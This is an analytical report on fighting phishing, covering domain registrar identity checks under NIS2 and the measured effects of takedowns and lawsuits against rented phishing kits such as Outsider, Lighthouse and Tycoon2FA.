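Article 28 of the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already requires member states to make registries and domain sellers keep accurate records of each owner's name, email address and phone number. These companies must publish their procedures for verifying the data and respond to justified requests for the data within 72 hours. The directive doesn't require every buyer to show an identity document. Denmark's .dk registry goes further and checks its customers' identities.

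Confirming an email address stops someone from entering random details, but a fraudster can open a new email account in minutes. An identity check is harder to pass, though a fraudster may use stolen documents or pay someone else to buy the domain. Both checks can still help with associated domain checks, because a confirmed phone number shared by several accounts is better evidence that the accounts are linked than an invented one.

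In the best-known estimate, Nosyk and colleagues associated contact checks with a 70% reduction in phishing domains. Domain Brief reports that CENTR, the association of European country-code registries, cited this figure but noted the researchers' warning against basing rules on it alone. CENTR credits the low abuse in European country-code domains to several measures, including cooperation with authorities. China's .cn still has a lot of abuse despite identity checks, which also suggests that a check alone isn't enough.

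The overall benefit could also be much smaller if phishers switch to other registrars. Suppose they buy 100 domains a week, half of them from registrars that then introduce checks and lose 70% of those sales. These registrars would sell 35 fewer phishing domains a week, but if phishers bought 25 of those elsewhere, the total would fall by only 10. A rule for all gTLDs would reduce this switching but not end it.

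Confirming a phone number takes an honest buyer little effort. Providing identity documents is a greater burden, particularly for people who lack papers the registrar accepts or who need to publish anonymously. It also leaves the registrar with sensitive records that somebody could steal. CENTR warns that smaller registries often lack automated tools and access to official registers, and it recommends stricter checks only where the risk is higher. The registry that praised associated domain checks works this way, keeping high-risk names offline until it is satisfied that they are legitimate.

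Honest bulk buyers include companies protecting their brands and agencies that build websites for clients. A check on the account would take them much less time than a check on every name. An agency that buys 500 names a year and takes ten minutes to prove its identity once would spend about a second per name. A fraudster who opens a new account for every ten names would have to pass the same check 50 times to buy as many.

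## Police and court action against sellers of phishing kits

An associated domain check covers only one buyer's domains. Someone who rents out a phishing kit may have hundreds of customers, who buy domains from different registrars under different names. Shutting down one seller could therefore disable thousands of fraud sites at once. The FBI, Google and Microsoft have tried this since September 2025. Where anyone has measured the results, activity fell sharply at first, but the kits didn't disappear.

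### One seller, many sites

A group based in China runs Outsider, a phishing kit that fraudsters use to send fake parcel, toll and parking messages. Google sued the group in June 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) lists the roles that Google described in its complaint. Developers write the software and page templates. Data brokers supply lists of people to target, and spammers provide the tools for texting them in bulk. Other members turn stolen card numbers into money and launder it, and a Telegram team recruits newcomers and keeps everyone in touch.

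Someone renting the kit needs few skills. For $88 a week or $200 a month, an automated Telegram account sold access to more than 290 templates and a control panel. Group-IB, a security firm that studied the kit, says the panel shows card details as the victim types them, even if the victim never submits the form. The renter can then make the page ask for a texted code, a PIN or approval in an app, depending on what the victim's bank requires.

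Group-IB found more than 230 active, paying users of the kit and linked the kit to more than 10,000 domains, or about 43 per user. A registrar that suspended every domain belonging to one user would leave the other users' sites running. But the sites took their settings from a control server, so seizing the seller's servers could in principle break many users' sites at once.

Some sellers also profit from the theft itself. Microsoft found that an older service, BulletProofLink, received a copy of the login details its customers stole.

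### The action against Outsider

Outsider gave its customers step-by-step instructions for using Google's Gemini and other AI tools. According to Google's complaint, a customer would ask an AI tool for the code of an innocent-looking page, such as one for redeeming a gift, and paste it into Outsider, which turned it into a working fraud site. Such a request isn't obviously criminal, so an AI company would struggle to refuse it without also refusing honest web designers.

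Google filed its lawsuit on 12 June 2026, at almost the same time as the FBI announced Operation Ghost Hook, its joint action with Google and the network company Lumen. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that the FBI said it had seized several domains of the group's main administration servers, an online shop on Shopify, about $100,000 from payment wallets, and thousands of domains registered through American providers. The FBI also redirected phishing domains to its own notice and used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information about the kit's customers.

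The seized money was a modest loss for the seller. If 230 customers each paid for a full month, Outsider would take in $46,000 to $88,000, depending on whether they paid monthly or weekly, so the FBI seized one or two months of rental income. The customer information could do more lasting damage if it helps investigators identify those customers. Google said it didn't know the real names of the people behind Outsider.

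Google identified 9,000 fake websites and more than 1.59 million fraudulent web addresses between 14 November 2025 and 14 April 2026. That is an average of 177 addresses per site. In *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*, Swift (2026) described the larger figure as more than 1.5 million fake websites, which greatly overstates the number of sites to take down.

Estimates of the losses differ even more. The FBI attributed 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses to Outsider since July 2023, while Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* put losses "in the millions". The FBI's total is about $491 a card. US sentencing guidelines count each stolen card as a loss of at least $500, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount per card instead of adding up what victims lost. The card count is probably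 more reliable. It comes to about 110,000 cards a month, close to the 126,000 a month that Darcula's users collected.

Recipients reported few of Outsider's texts. In the two weeks to 1 June, the group sent Android users 2.5 million texts with links to its sites, and users flagged 55,000 of them as spam, or about one in 45.

### Whether Outsider came back

Three weeks after the FBI's announcement, Group-IB received a text that imitated Singapore's Land Transport Authority and led to an Outsider page. Group-IB found more than 700 new Outsider pages within a month of the lawsuit. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) correctly presents this as a sign that the takedown failed to stop the kit, but 700 new pages could still be a large drop from the number before the takedown.

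The size of the difference depends on whether Group-IB counted pages or domains, because it uses both words for the 700. It doesn't give a period for the domains, which it may have collected at any time before publishing the research in September. The table compares each reading with an earlier monthly average, using Group-IB's 100,000 pages over six months and Google's 9,000 sites over five.

| What the 700 might be | Earlier monthly average | Fall |
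|---|---|---|
| Pages found in one month | 16,700 pages | 96% |
| Domains found in one month | 1,800 sites | 61% |
| Domains found in the twelve weeks to publication | 1,800 sites | 86% |

All three suggest that Outsider shrank considerably. The actual drop could be smaller, because Group-IB recognises the kit's sites by their file names and would miss new sites if the developers renamed the files after June.

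Even a temporary fall in card theft can protect many people. If theft through Outsider dropped by 61% for one month, about 67,000 fewer cards would be stolen. If half of that theft moved to other kits, the reduction would still be around 34,000 cards.

### Other kits and other courts

Google had sued the sellers of a similar kit, Lighthouse, seven months earlier. It listed 25 unknown defendants and said the kit had harmed more than a million people in 120 countries, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel* reported that Lighthouse's sellers claimed to have more than 300 support staff.

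Both suits rely on trademark law and on RICO, the American racketeering law. Fraudsters had copied the Google, Google Play and YouTube logos onto fake pages, which gave Google grounds to sue even though other people had lost the money. RICO allows a plaintiff to treat developers, spammers and launderers as one criminal enterprise, so Google doesn't have to show that each of them ran each site.

Google won an injunction against Lighthouse within weeks (Lee, 2025, *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse*). In the Outsider case, a judge barred the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text scams (Law360, *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). People in China whom Google can't name are unlikely to obey an American judge, so such orders are useful mainly when they get American companies to cut off a group's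 domains, servers and accounts. Google's general counsel wrote that "litigation alone won't end this".

In September 2025, Microsoft obtained a US court order and worked with Cloudflare to disrupt RaccoonO365, a much smaller seller. CircleID's *Chasing After RacoonO365 IoCs Using DNS and Domain Intelligence* says the sellers had earned about $100,000 in cryptocurrency and their customers had stolen more than 5,000 sets of login details.

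| Kit | Action | Legal basis | Domains | Measured aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaccoonO365 | Microsoft and Cloudflare, September 2025 | US court order | Hundreds | None known |
| Lighthouse | Google, November 2025 | RICO and trademark suit | Not given | None known |
| Outsider | FBI, Google and Lumen, June 2026 | FBI seizures; RICO and trademark suit | Thousands | More than 700 new pages or domains |

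The missing figures for Lighthouse might have shown whether renters switch kits. Google's published count of Outsider sites begins on 14 November 2025, two days after the company sued Lighthouse. If Google also has counts from October, it could check whether Outsider grew as Lighthouse came under pressure.

### A smaller kit or less fraud?

The best-measured case is Tycoon2FA, a rented phishing kit that Microsoft and its partners disrupted in early March 2026. The two available measurements conflict. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* found that activity fell to 25% of its usual level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to normal. Microsoft (2026) reported in its review of April to June that phishing linked to Tycoon2FA was down 92%.

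Microsoft and CrowdStrike could both be right if the kit recovered at first and declined later. They also have different data, since Microsoft monitors a vast amount of email and CrowdStrike deals with break-ins at its own customers. Microsoft led the operation and has a reason to present it as a success, but CrowdStrike's figures may come from far fewer cases.

CrowdStrike's staff were soon dealing with as many compromised cloud accounts each day as in early 2026. That result matters more to victims, because it makes no difference to them which kit the thief rented. APWG's count of phishing sites also rose by 10% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Microsoft was recording the 92% fall. Phishing overall can therefore grow while one kit collapses, though these figures don't prove that Tycoon2FA's renters moved to other kits.

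The clearest sign that kits get replaced is still Magic Mouse, which took over from Darcula and outgrew it. Arrests don't necessarily stop a seller's customers either. DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part V* (2026) describes a network that spreads malware through fake websites and appears to rent out its tools much as phishing kit sellers do. Days after Chinese police reportedly arrested several people connected to the network in June 2026, several of its customers were still registering hundreds of new domains. FUNNULL also kept buying domains after the United States sanctioned it.

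Most kits are also too small for their removal to show up in the totals. Interisle counted 914,576 domains that fraudsters bought for phishing between May and July 2026. Outsider's 1,800 new sites a month would come to about 5,400 over three months, equal to 0.6% of that total.

In October 2026 Microsoft went after a larger target, a group of Chinese-language phishing kits. Working with Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, it seized domains linked to the services YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man (Ahmed, 2026, *Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains*). Criminals had used the kits to send more than a billion messages to over 75,000 organisations in under ten months, according to *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem* (Kapko, 2026). Microsoft detected 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter. At that rate, the billion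 messages would be only about 4% of the phishing email it detected over the same period.

A bank could measure how much a seizure reduces fraud by comparing how many of its customers' cards are stolen through fake websites each week before and after the seizure. The count would need to include sites built with any kit, because counting only the seized kit's sites would miss fraud by renters who switch to another. The bank would also need to repeat the comparison for several seizures, because weekly thefts also vary with the seasons and with individual campaigns.

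### Whether AI makes seizures less useful

So far, sellers of phishing kits have mostly added AI to what they rent out, though it could make kits unnecessary by letting fraudsters build their own tools. Outsider's customers used AI to design a page but still needed the kit to capture card details and ask for codes at the right moment. Google Cloud reports that Chinese-language services now offer AI page generators and help reaching victims in particular regions. One of them, YY Lai Yu, supports phishing in 119 countries and focuses on Japan.

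EvilTokens was also rented out. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes it as an AI-powered kit for attacking Outlook email accounts. According to *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026), two people were under arrest by late September 2026 and the operation against the kit had seized dozens of websites.

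Police have an advantage for now because beginners who couldn't otherwise run a scam depend on a seller whose servers, payment wallets and customer records investigators can seize. Kits also make sites easier to recognise. All of Outsider's sites requested a settings file with the same unusual name, so a single search could find sites belonging to many renters, even though AI can give every page a different design.

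Experienced gangs may not depend on sellers for long. Fear of arrest gives them a stronger reason to write their own kits than the $88 weekly rent does, especially now that the FBI has collected information about Outsider's customers. The rent is small compared with the cost of sending messages. If AI makes the programming easy enough, successful seizures could drive the most capable fraudsters to build private tools, leaving mainly beginners on the rented ones.

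AI also helps sellers rebuild after a seizure. A developer who still has the source code mainly needs new servers and domains, and one who has lost it could use AI to rewrite much of it. New sellers can enter the market more easily too. Barracuda's count of known kits doubled in 2025. If the same renters spread across twice as many sellers, each seizure would affect half as many renters on average.

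Researchers could track what share of phishing pages match a known kit. If that share fell while the total number of pages stayed level, fraudsters would probably be switching to private tools, or sellers would be getting better at disguising their kits. Either way, seizing a seller's servers would disable a smaller share of phishing pages.

A gang with its own software still has to turn stolen cards into cash, and money launderers may serve buyers of many kits. Operation Ghost Hook was part of a wider FBI campaign, Operation Riptide, which also targets money-laundering networks. In another part of that campaign, the Justice Department seized infrastructure behind the Huione Group's money-laundering services.
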